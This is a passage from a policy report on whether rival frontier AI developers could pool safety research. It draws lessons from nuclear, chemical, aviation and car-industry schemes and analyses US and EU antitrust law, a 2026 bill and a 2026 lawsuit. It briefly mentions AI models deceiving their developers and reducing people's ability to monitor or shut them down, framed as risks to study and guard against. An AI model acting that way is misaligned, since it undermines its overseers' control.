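MCC's experience seems to conflict with the Japanese finding that consortia do best at basic research. The explanation may be that basic findings are useful only to companies with their own experts. Issues in Science and Technology's *Collaborative R&D* argues that members need to do some of their own research in the same field to absorb what a consortium learns. Many Japanese firms ran parallel programmes, while MCC kept its researchers largely separate from its members' product teams. Frontier developers already have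 their own safety teams, so in this respect they are more like the Japanese firms.

### Which lessons apply to AI developers?

SEMATECH's members refused to share process know-how, and AI companies would probably refuse to share their training recipes. A research pool that leaves out engineering work would avoid that dispute, but it could drift towards the least sensitive topics, as SEMATECH did. Most industry-led consortia work on problems with a horizon of only three to five years, according to Issues in Science and Technology. An AI consortium might begin by studying why deception detectors fail and end up maintaining a shared set of tests.

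Chipmakers could also tell whether cooperation was benefiting them. Better machines raised yields, and Intel could estimate how much it saved. AI companies may not know whether an accident would have happened without a safety finding, so they could easily come to doubt the value of shared research, as MCC's members did.

Issues in Science and Technology warns that an industry that agrees on a single technical vision too early may overlook better approaches. SEMATECH worked on a mature technology with a clear next step, making circuits smaller. But nobody knows which methods will make advanced AI safe, so developers who pool their research would do better to share what they have learned than to divide the field into one project per problem.

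For American AI companies, the nearest equivalent to Japan's chipmakers is the Chinese developers that have been copying their models. The American companies' exchange about distillation suggests that this threat gives them a reason to protect their products together, but only a weak reason to cooperate on safety. A shared fear of accidents would be a better basis for pooling safety research, though a possible accident puts less pressure on a company than a competitor that is already taking its customers. SEMATECH's members also considered companies outside the consortium their most dangerous rivals, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also one another's main rivals.

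No government is known to fund a safety research pool among frontier AI developers. The developers could probably afford one without help, and SEMATECH's members kept paying after the Defense Department's subsidy ended. But the department had also required SEMATECH to write a detailed operating plan and spend at least 20% of its budget on outside research, and department officials had attended board meetings. A government that contributed even a small amount to an AI consortium could ask for similar oversight, which would give the public some say in research that the members keep secret.

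AI companies share some suppliers of chips and computing power, but better chips would mostly make models more capable. The closest equivalent for safety is the outside organisations that test models or develop tools for examining how they work. Competing developers could pay them to build better tests, and each could use the tests without telling the others how it trains its models. SEMATECH's experience suggests that companies would find this much easier than sharing their own findings. Like SEMATECH's equipment makers, the outside testers would need assurances that their methods would not leak to competitors. Such an arrangement could be very useful, but it would fund suppliers jointly rather than pool research, because Firm A could pay its share and still tell Firms B and C nothing about its own detector.

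## What happened when rivals pooled safety knowledge?

Competitors in the nuclear, chemical, aviation and car industries have pooled knowledge about safety or pollution. The nuclear and aviation schemes probably made their industries safer. Members of the chemical industry's scheme cleaned up more slowly than other chemical companies. The US government accused carmakers of using joint research to keep anti-smog equipment off cars.

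Only the carmakers came close to pooling research. The other industries shared inspection results, codes of practice or flight records. But all of these industries, including the carmakers, had to persuade companies to reveal their weaknesses and then to act on what they learned, as an AI consortium would have to.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The whole industry lost public trust, although only one company had the accident. By the end of the year, American nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at all their plants. The title of the best-known account, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the operators' position, since an accident at any plant could close the rest.

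INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team spends around two weeks watching operators at work and checking maintenance. It includes staff borrowed from other utilities, who take home what they learn. INPO gives its report to the plant's owner in confidence, with a rating from 1 (best) to 5. It also collects reports of equipment failures and near-accidents and sends the lessons to all its members.

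INPO does not make its plant ratings public, but once a year it brings the utilities' chief executives together and shows them how each plant scored. An executive whose plant scored badly has to face the other executives, whose businesses that plant endangers.

The ratings also affect insurance. The utilities jointly own a company that insures their plants against damage, so each helps pay for the others' accidents. That insurer requires INPO membership and charges less for well-rated plants. A commenter on a post by the nuclear power writer Devanney recalled from a book, without giving names, that INPO's early leaders got a couple of chief executives fired and could threaten a plant's insurance. Something similar happened at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania.

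INPO had criticised Philadelphia Electric, owner of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote to Philadelphia Electric's board that the company's management had to change. Within weeks the chief executive announced his retirement and the company's president resigned.

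The episode suggests that INPO needed the regulator. Confidential criticism and embarrassment in front of other executives had not fixed the plant, and the company's leaders left only after the NRC had cut off its income. But INPO spoke for the rest of the industry, so it could tell the board that the chief executive was the problem, which a regulator can't easily do.

Critics thought the NRC relied on the industry far too much. POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* (1999), a report by an American watchdog group, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". It also quotes a commissioner who said in 1985 that the NRC put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50%. The United States had no such accident in that time, though at those odds the industry may have been lucky.

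American nuclear plants became more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. Rees considers the change in safety standards and management extraordinary, and the success of self-regulation surprising. It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident and operators gained experience. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison.

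INPO's system has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. In 2007 Peach Bottom was in trouble again, this time because its guards were sleeping on duty.

American utilities had an advantage that AI developers lack. In 1979 most of them were regional monopolies, so a utility that helped another run its reactor safely didn't risk losing customers to it.

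### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. According to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004), the American chemical industry's trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 in response to the industry's poor public image. Members promised to follow codes of good practice on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely.

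Trade associations don't usually impose such duties, because companies can get many of the benefits of an association's lobbying without joining. In a chapter on these codes, Nash explains that they have emerged only in industries that citizens and government see as untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe.

Responsible Care mainly set standards, though members also advised one another on how to meet them. For its first decade, members largely assessed their own progress, and nobody published a list of the companies that had fallen short.

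Economists and sociologists disagreed about whether such a scheme could work. Its supporters expected members to copy the best companies among them until good practice became normal. Sceptics expected some companies to join to improve their reputation and then do very little. King and Lenox tested these predictions in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the emissions that plants report to the US government's register of toxic releases.

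King and Lenox compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from its size and type of product, because big plants emit more than small ones and some products are dirtier to make than others. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved. Their sample covered about 1,500 companies, according to Lenox in the *Duke Chronicle*, a student newspaper (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

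Members reduced their pollution, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. For instance, a member might have cut its emissions from 100 tons to 80 while a similar non-member cut them from 100 to 70. The member could truthfully advertise a 20% reduction, and only a comparison with the non-member would show that the programme had not helped. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

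Lenox discusses three reasons why schemes like this fail. Companies with bad records may be the most eager to join, because they have the most to gain from a better reputation (adverse selection). After joining, they may put in less effort than they promised, because nobody can see how much they do (moral hazard). And companies outside the scheme can free-ride on the industry's better image.

Adverse selection could make the programme look worse than it was, if the companies that joined would have improved slowly anyway. Later plant-level estimates are not very reassuring on this point. In several versions of the calculation, members' plants raised their air pollution by 7–9% relative to non-members' plants, after adjusting for output and the chemicals' toxicity. The average plant was cutting the same measure by about 6% a year, so members lost more than a year of normal progress.

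In the 2000s the trade association began requiring members to be certified by outside auditors, which made it much harder for a company to join and do nothing. But the auditors certify a company's management system (its procedures for setting targets, training staff and correcting mistakes) rather than its emissions, and a company with good procedures can still pollute. The results above come from before certification, so they show that the original scheme failed, but not whether the stricter one works.

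The nuclear and chemical industries had each suffered a frightening accident and feared another. But a nuclear operator expected inspections, had to explain a bad rating to other chief executives, and could see its insurance costs rise, while a chemical company that ignored Responsible Care in the 1990s faced no comparable pressure.

### Aviation and the neutral data holder

Airlines share safety data through a US programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, started it with the industry in October 2007. According to ASIAS's own history, its founders won trust by guaranteeing that sensitive and proprietary information would be used only to advance safety.

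Airlines send flight data and voluntary staff reports of mistakes and hazards to ASIAS rather than to one another. ASIAS stores them with MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, in a form that doesn't identify the source. MITRE combines them with data from the FAA, aircraft manufacturers and public sources, and looks for dangerous patterns.

Suppose a certain kind of unsafe landing approach happens once in every 100,000 flights. An airline with 50,000 flights a year has a 61% chance of seeing none that year. If it sees one, it can't tell whether the cause was a one-off mistake or a badly designed approach route. Twenty such airlines would see about ten cases between them, which may be enough to show that most happened at the same airport. The US National Business Aviation Association's *Safety Data Sharing* makes the same point about small operators, many of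 which don't generate enough data to understand their own risks.

Airlines therefore gain a lot from pooling their data and risk little. MITRE doesn't fly aircraft, so it has no commercial use for the data, and rival airlines see only combined results. NBAA describes confidentiality and non-punitive reporting as foundational values of the programme. Without them, a pilot who reported a mistake might lose a licence, and an airline that contributed honest records might give the regulator evidence against itself.

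Participation grew under these terms. About eleven years after its launch, the programme had 47 airlines, 88 business operators and 12 universities, according to Mark in *NBAA Encourages Members to Participate in Safety Data Sharing*.

The effect of ASIAS on accidents is much less certain. Aviation Week's *What ASIAS Has Wrought* credits the programme with 19 safety enhancements, but that number doesn't show how many accidents they prevented. Michael Huerta, a former head of the FAA, said the programme had "directly contributed" to the country's safety record, but his agency paid for it, so his statement isn't independent evidence.

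MITRE's *Global Safety Data Aggregation Processing* (2021) cites an 83% fall in the risk of dying on a US commercial flight between 1998 and 2008. The ASIAS data bank existed for only the last fifteen months of that period, so it can't have caused much of the fall. MITRE attributes the improvement to better aircraft, air traffic management and regulation, and to programmes such as the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint effort by government and industry. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, ASIAS grew out of that team's work. The figure is some evidence that rivals can improve safety by analysing accidents together, but very little evidence about the effect of ASIAS.

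Airlines also have less room to cheat than members of a research pool would. Flight recorders produce data on every trip, so MITRE could notice if an airline stopped sending them. If a member of a research pool shared nothing, the other members would find it much harder to know why.

### American carmakers and smog

By the early 1950s, researchers had identified cars as a major cause of smog in Los Angeles. American carmakers began cooperating on the problem in 1953, and on 1 July 1955 they signed an agreement to share their patents on pollution controls. Each company would give the others "all technical data and other information" about the devices the agreement covered, through a committee of their trade association (Real, 1973, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*). They also agreed, through another committee, not to publish their development data or offer a finished device to the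 public unless every company consented.

The carmakers did pool research. A later court order lists 80 reports from one of their technical panels between October 1967 and June 1969, including some on Toyota's catalytic converters and Ford's ceramic exhaust reactors. But the panel also discussed product plans. On 17 December 1968, American Motors, Chrysler, Ford and General Motors presented the pollution controls they intended to use on their 1970 models, so each knew the others' plans well before the cars went on sale.

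On 10 January 1969, the Justice Department sued those four companies and their trade association. The complaint, reprinted in the Congressional Record (1969), accused them of agreeing not to compete on pollution control and of arranging three delays:

- In 1961 they put off a device that feeds leaking engine gases back into the engine to be burned. They could have fitted it nationwide to 1962 models, and some companies were willing to, but they agreed to wait until 1963 outside California.
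- In late 1962 and 1963 they held back an improvement to the same device, although California's regulators had indicated that they would make it compulsory.
- In early 1964 they agreed to tell California that exhaust controls were technologically impossible before the 1967 models, although all of them could fit the controls to 1966 models.

The companies had little to gain by moving first. According to Time's *Autos*, the engine-gas device cost the buyer $5 to $10, but everyone in the city benefited from the cleaner air. A carmaker that fitted a device early would also have shown regulators that it was feasible, and regulators could then have required the whole industry to fit it. As long as all the carmakers waited, regulators had to rely on the industry's claims about what was feasible. The government alleged that California got exhaust controls on 1966 models only because companies outside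 the car industry had developed their own.

The carmakers denied the charges and described the arrangement as ordinary joint research, which the federal government had encouraged. Chrysler warned that the suit would "inevitably inhibit" such work. Others had long doubted the industry's good faith. S. Smith Griswold, who ran air pollution control in Los Angeles County, said in 1964 that everything the industry could do about exhaust had been technically possible ten years earlier.

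The Justice Department settled the case in October 1969, so no court ever ruled on the question. Nineteen members of Congress had asked for an open trial, partly so that cities could use the evidence to sue for damages. The carmakers admitted nothing and paid no fine, but they accepted a ban on agreeing to delay pollution controls and had to license their shared patents free to anyone who wanted them. According to a summary of Curtis (1981) in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc.*, the settlement also barred them from exchanging confidential information about the technology and from presenting a united front to regulators.

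States and cities brought their own suits, and many asked the court to make the companies fit pollution controls to cars they had already sold. Judge Real dismissed 34 of these cases in 1973. For the purpose of the ruling, he assumed that the companies had agreed to some delay, but held that antitrust law exists to protect competition and couldn't be used to clean the air. He also called the results of the joint research "less than spectacular" and wrote that some companies had often used the agreement for selfish aims. The companies' opponents conceded that the carmakers had been "competing like crazy" since the settlement.

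The ban on sharing was temporary. In 1981 the Justice Department agreed with the carmakers not to renew part of the settlement, but Judge Curtis set that agreement aside because they had not followed the required public procedure. The *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California then allowed lawful joint research again. It still barred the carmakers from agreeing to delay devices or restricting each other's decisions about installation dates. If they agreed to limit publicity about their research, they had to send the government a copy of the agreement. These rules lasted five years.

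### German carmakers and cleaner diesel

Forty years after the smog suit, German carmakers showed more clearly how technical cooperation can hold back a technology. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, met regularly to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by spraying it with AdBlue, a urea solution that turns harmful nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water.

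A car that uses more AdBlue can clean its exhaust more thoroughly, but it needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. From June 2009 to October 2014, the companies coordinated their tank sizes and how far a car should go between refills. They also shared their assumptions about how much AdBlue a car would use. Each company could therefore be fairly sure that its rivals would not clean exhaust much better than the law required, so it had less reason to do so itself. IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers 875 million for restricting competition* notes that the companies already had the technology to do better.

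The cartel came to light because Daimler, one of its members, reported it. Daimler applied for leniency, and officials inspected the companies' premises in October 2017, according to JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen* (2021). In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, while Daimler paid nothing. The fines included a 20% discount because the case was so novel, according to Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers for jeopardising* (2021). DieselNet reports that this was the first time the EU had punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, without any price fixing or division of customers.

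The Commission did not object to most of the cooperation. In a letter published as European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), its competition department lists eight activities that it saw no reason to investigate further. For example:

- The carmakers had jointly developed software to control the dose of AdBlue. Each company set it up separately for its own models, and nothing suggested that the shared software made the systems less effective.
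- They had agreed on a standard opening for the AdBlue tank, which let drivers use any bottle or pump.
- They had written minimum quality requirements for parts, but each company could demand more.
- They had discussed where drivers would refill, using only anonymous, combined figures on expected demand.

Sharing software left the companies free to compete to build the cleanest car, but coordinating tank sizes ended much of that competition. Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner responsible, said the case was about "how legitimate cooperation went wrong".

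As in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, the companies could profit by agreeing to improve less. AI developers could do the same with pooled safety research. Three firms might share everything they know about detecting deception, then agree that none will install a detector before next year. Each would be keeping its promise to share, so none would be breaking the rules against withholding.

### Why did some schemes work better?

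The schemes that seem to have worked gave the information to a separate organisation with its own staff. INPO had inspectors who could check what a plant's owner told them, and MITRE analysed data that airlines would not have shown one another. The carmakers instead managed their pools through committees of their own engineers, who could easily move from discussing how a device worked to discussing when to use it.

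Government also played a different role in each case. The NRC could close a plant that ignored INPO, while the FAA encouraged airlines to share safety information by helping to protect them from punishment. In California, regulators relied on the carmakers' account of what was possible until outside companies proved it wrong. An AI regulator that knew less about safety methods than the members of a research pool would depend on them in the same way.

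The evidence of failure is better than the evidence of success. Responsible Care is the only one of these schemes that researchers have tested against a good comparison group, and it did badly. INPO and ASIAS look much better, but their industries were also improving for other reasons.

| Scheme | What members shared | Who checked | Sanction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO, from 1979 | Inspection results and lessons from failures | INPO's inspectors, with staff from other utilities | Embarrassment before other chief executives, dearer insurance and, behind these, the NRC's power to close plants | Plants became much more reliable, but INPO's share of the credit is uncertain |
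| Responsible Care, before outside certification | Codes of practice and advice | Mostly the members themselves | Almost none | Members cut pollution more slowly than the industry as a whole |
| ASIAS, from 2007 | Flight data and staff reports, without names | MITRE, which holds and analyses the data | None for honest reports, since the programme depends on trust | Many airlines joined, and the programme produced 19 safety enhancements, with no clear measure of accidents prevented |
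| US carmakers, 1955–1969 | Patents, technical data and product plans | A committee of their trade association | None until the government sued, then a court order without a fine | The government alleged three delays to pollution controls, and the case never went to trial |
| German carmakers, 2009–2014 | Technical knowledge, tank sizes and refill ranges | Nobody outside the group | Fines of €875 million, with immunity for Daimler | They avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required |

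## Does competition law allow it?

American competition (antitrust) law probably allows AI developers to pool fundamental safety research as long as they keep prices, release dates and other product decisions out of it. An agreement to slow or pause development is much riskier, and could be illegal even if safety is its only aim. Most of the legal debate in 2026 has been about such slowdowns, but the debate is relevant to a research pool because the same companies, and often the same people, would be discussing both.

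### How courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains someone's trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

As Felstead explains, some agreements are illegal per se, or automatically, including those between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. Courts don't ask whether such an agreement did any harm or had a good purpose, because these agreements are so likely to be harmful. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. This takes much longer, but it gives the companies a chance to justify what they did.

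The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can all enforce these laws. But businesses and individuals bring most antitrust cases, and they can normally recover three times their losses, so a sympathetic government can only partly protect a consortium.

Suppose Firms A, B and C share what they know about why deception detectors fail, but each still decides for itself what to build, what to charge and when to release it. A court would probably apply the rule of reason. The firms could argue that they avoid duplicating research and can all offer better products. A challenger could reply that firms that share everything have less reason to do research, as some of the economic models predict. Felstead thinks most safety collaborations would probably survive such a case.

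Sharing release plans is riskier. If Firm A reveals that its next model will come out in June, Firm B knows it can take its time until then. This weakens competition even if the two firms never agree on anything. If they do agree on a date, a court could treat the agreement as a restriction on output, which is illegal per se. The risk of sharing test results from unreleased models is somewhere in between, because a rival may be able to work out from them when a model is coming and how good it will be.

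Dividing up work can also raise competition concerns if the firms divide customers as well as research. Firm A could study deception while Firm B studies jailbreaks, and each could share its results. But if they agreed that Firm A would sell only to businesses and Firm B only to consumers, they would be dividing the market.

### Why an agreed pause is riskier

Felstead considers four ways in which developers could pause work after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

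| How developers pause | Legal risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| They sign a contract to pause together | High, because a court could treat it as an output restriction and find it illegal per se |
| Each signs a contract with the same outside auditor, who tells all of them to pause if one company's model fails | In between. Objective tests and an independent auditor support using the rule of reason, but one firm's failure still stops another firm's work |
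| A law requires them to pause | None, because they are obeying the law |

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that firm commitments, ways for developers to check on one another and penalties for cheating would make a pause effective, but a plaintiff could also use them to prove an agreement. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival close to AGI raises a similar problem. OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but it and the rival would have to agree on the terms of any help.

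The rule of reason might not make a pause lawful either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought their products. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

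The engineers' case is less of a threat to a research pool, whose members don't need to argue that competition is dangerous. They can point to lower costs and better products, which courts accept as benefits. This makes dual-use research the easiest kind to defend in court, although companies are least willing to share it.

### The cooperative research law

Congress passed a law to encourage joint research in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993. Its supporters had argued that the fear of lawsuits was holding back American technology. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, as it is now called, doesn't exempt joint research from antitrust law, but it reduces the risk in three ways:

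- Courts must use the rule of reason to judge a research venture that rests on a contract.
- Members who notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing are liable only for actual losses, instead of three times as much. If a court found that a venture had cost customers $100 million, its members would owe $100 million rather than $300 million.
- Members who win a case may be able to recover their legal fees.

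The law defines a research venture broadly enough to include theoretical analysis, experiments and the exchange of research information, which covers much of what a safety research pool would do. The definition excludes agreements that restrict how members market or supply their products, as well as exchanges of price, cost or marketing information that the research doesn't require. The law would therefore protect joint work on a deception detector, but not an agreement to delay installing it. The US government accused carmakers of arranging similar delays.

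The law also excludes from its protection most agreements that require members to share inventions developed outside the venture. In a pool, each firm does its research in its own laboratory, so the contract would have to make that research part of the venture. Otherwise, the law might not protect a duty to share the results.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that AI developers generally won't be able to use the notification procedure because their research moves too fast for formal contracts. For instance, a researcher at Firm A might discover a jailbreak that also works on Firm B's model and want to call someone there that afternoon. If company lawyers had to draft a contract first, attackers might find the jailbreak before Firm B heard of it.

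This objection is good for urgent warnings but weaker for a research pool. Members would need a contract anyway to protect their secrets, and once they had notified the agencies, they could share results for years. The main difficulty would be describing the research in advance. A contract about one kind of detector might not cover a different method discovered six months later, so members would have to define the field broadly or keep updating their notification.

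The European Union has a somewhat similar rule. A 2023 regulation, known as a block exemption, automatically exempts qualifying research agreements from the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements. Felstead quotes the regulation's rationale that cooperation is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills, assets or activities. But competitors qualify only if their combined market share is 25% or less, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together could easily exceed. They could still defend their agreement on its merits, but they would lack the certainty that the exemption provides.

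### The missing guidelines

From 2000 to 2024, companies could also consult guidelines in which the Justice Department and the FTC explained how they judged collaborations between competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones" for arrangements the agencies presumed lawful. One covered competitors with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it.

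Felstead doubts that these particular limits would have helped frontier developers, because there are so few such firms. If all six members of the Frontier Model Forum pooled their research, it would be hard to find three comparable efforts outside. The safety zone for research favoured small groups with strong rivals outside, whereas in several of the models described earlier, society does best when most or all firms join.

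In December 2024, the Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies said the guidelines no longer gave reliable guidance for modern markets, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. The withdrawal didn't change the law, but it left companies less sure how the agencies would apply it. The FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the previous administration had acted "out of spite and resentment". In February 2026, the agencies asked for public comments by 24 April on what new guidelines should contain. Several respondents, including RAND, asked for guidance on AI security.

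The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They do not appear to have published a draft by early December.

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review of a planned collaboration. The department may reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it does, or that it won't say. Even a favourable reply states only the department's present intentions and doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. Felstead suggests that AI developers may have avoided asking because a refusal to answer would leave them more uncertain than before. Just Security objects that these reviews often take months. That is too slow for an urgent threat, but it seems tolerable for a consortium that members expect to last for years.

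### What the 2026 bill would protect

A bipartisan pair of U.S. senators and a bipartisan pair of representatives introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on 23 July 2026. The bill would give AI developers much firmer protection by letting them share information and assistance about certain AI security risks without breaking antitrust law. They could also agree to delay or limit AI development or release to reduce those risks.

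The bill covers six kinds of risk:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health.
- AI substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down, including through deceptive behaviour.
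- AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these outcomes.
- Someone could gain unauthorised access to AI, either creating one of these dangers or benefiting one of the four countries.

Firm A's findings about deception detectors would probably qualify, because a model that deceives its developer is harder to monitor. The firm could share them without a contract or prior notice to anyone. It could also send Firm B software, data or staff, since the bill counts all of these as assistance. This protection is broader than a pool of fundamental research needs.

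But the bill would require companies to share for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a listed risk. It defines this to mean that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they do may serve any other purpose. A finding about which lies a detector misses could pass that test. A training method like RLHF, which also makes a model more useful to customers, might well fail it. This would give companies almost the opposite incentives to the rule of reason, under which commercial benefits help to justify an agreement.

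A company that received information would also have to use it for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. If Firm B used Firm A's finding mainly to make its chatbot cheaper to run, Firm B would lose its protection.

The exemption would be a defence in court, so it would not stop anyone from suing. The companies would have to prove it more likely than not that they had acted in good faith and solely for the permitted purpose. The sharing provision would not permit price fixing, dividing markets, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. A developer shut out of a pool might call its exclusion a boycott, so a pool that kept its findings from outsiders would need a good reason for its choice of members.

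The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an arrangement that was likely to increase the listed risks overall, even if its members had good intentions. For example, an Attorney General who thought a research pool's shared safety findings were helping companies release dangerous models sooner could try to shut the pool down.

The rules for coordinated delays are different. Before a delay began, the companies would have to tell the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict, but they would not need its approval. The list of forbidden conduct applies only to sharing, so anyone challenging a delay would have to rely mainly on the exclusive-purpose test. The bill would also keep the notices secret, so customers might never learn which products companies had agreed to hold back.

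The bill follows the example of cybersecurity. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to sharing information about cyber threats. Many companies were still unsure, and in December 2015 Congress passed an explicit exemption. Just Security argues that the 2015 law may not have changed much about what was legal, but made companies much more certain about it. The analysis comes from people at the Law Reform Institute, which proposed similar legislation in 2025 and advised the bill's sponsors, so it is not neutral.

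Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the development of competing products. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok nationwide, and argue that a slowdown would make those subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They seek triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement.

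The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests on what the companies' leaders said in public. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis responded favourably the same day. Amodei had written that it would help for the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". On 14 September, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier.

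The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. Stan reports that they also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's reply shows they meant to go ahead anyway. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

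The plaintiffs' hardest task will probably be proving an agreement. Executives can praise a rival's proposal without promising to do anything, and courts have held that competitors don't break Section 1 merely by watching one another and acting alike. The plaintiffs have no internal documents or confidential witnesses. Still, Lehane's statement shows that at least three of the companies were also talking in private, and the plaintiffs may obtain records of those talks if the case goes ahead.

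The suit shows how private safety work between rivals can become evidence of an agreement about something else, though it is not about pooled research and a win for the plaintiffs would not make research pools illegal. The plaintiffs are also using Amodei's question as evidence, which could discourage companies from asking publicly what the law allows. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on the main claims.

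### Is antitrust law really what stops companies from sharing?

Some people close to the industry say that antitrust concerns limit cooperation. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had to take a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it at all. This suggests that the exchange about copied models described earlier is quite limited. Just Security adds that employees of leading developers often mention their lawyers' antitrust concerns in private discussions. Those lawyers have good reason to be cautious, because they may be blamed if the company is sued over a joint project but get little credit if the project prevents an accident.

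Others think the companies are exaggerating the problem. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, describes several routes to joint safety work and argues that existing law leaves developers more room for it than the debate suggests. The Frontier Model Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement, although it took their lawyers and technical experts about a year.

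Critics of an exemption also doubt the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for one "a ruse". The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Another American official was more cautious and said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

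In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of unnamed antitrust experts whether companies need special protection to coordinate the release of new AI capabilities (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that the agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh safety against competition, and pointed to the engineers' case. At least one would accept an exemption because they feared that informal coordination would gradually weaken competition.

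The critics have a strong case against a broad exemption for slowdowns, because it could let the leading companies protect their position in the name of safety. Their case against sharing findings about why safety methods fail is much weaker, because sharing doesn't require anyone to produce less or charge more. If a pool left release decisions to each member, clear guidelines or a favourable business review might be enough without an exemption.

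It is hard to tell how much of the companies' reluctance comes from legal concerns. Just Security concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation, and a company that wants to keep a valuable finding to itself can easily blame antitrust law. Several developers could test this by submitting a specific research-pooling agreement to the Justice Department for review. When Felstead wrote in 2025, no frontier developer was known to have asked for such a review.

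## What rules could keep members contributing and secrets inside?

A research pool needs confidentiality rules to stop outsiders from using its findings without contributing, and contribution rules to stop members from doing the same. Companies routinely sign confidentiality agreements, but these protect documents and data much better than ideas, which are most of what a pool would share. Contribution rules are even harder to enforce, because members can't see the findings that another member withholds.

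### What a confidentiality agreement would cover

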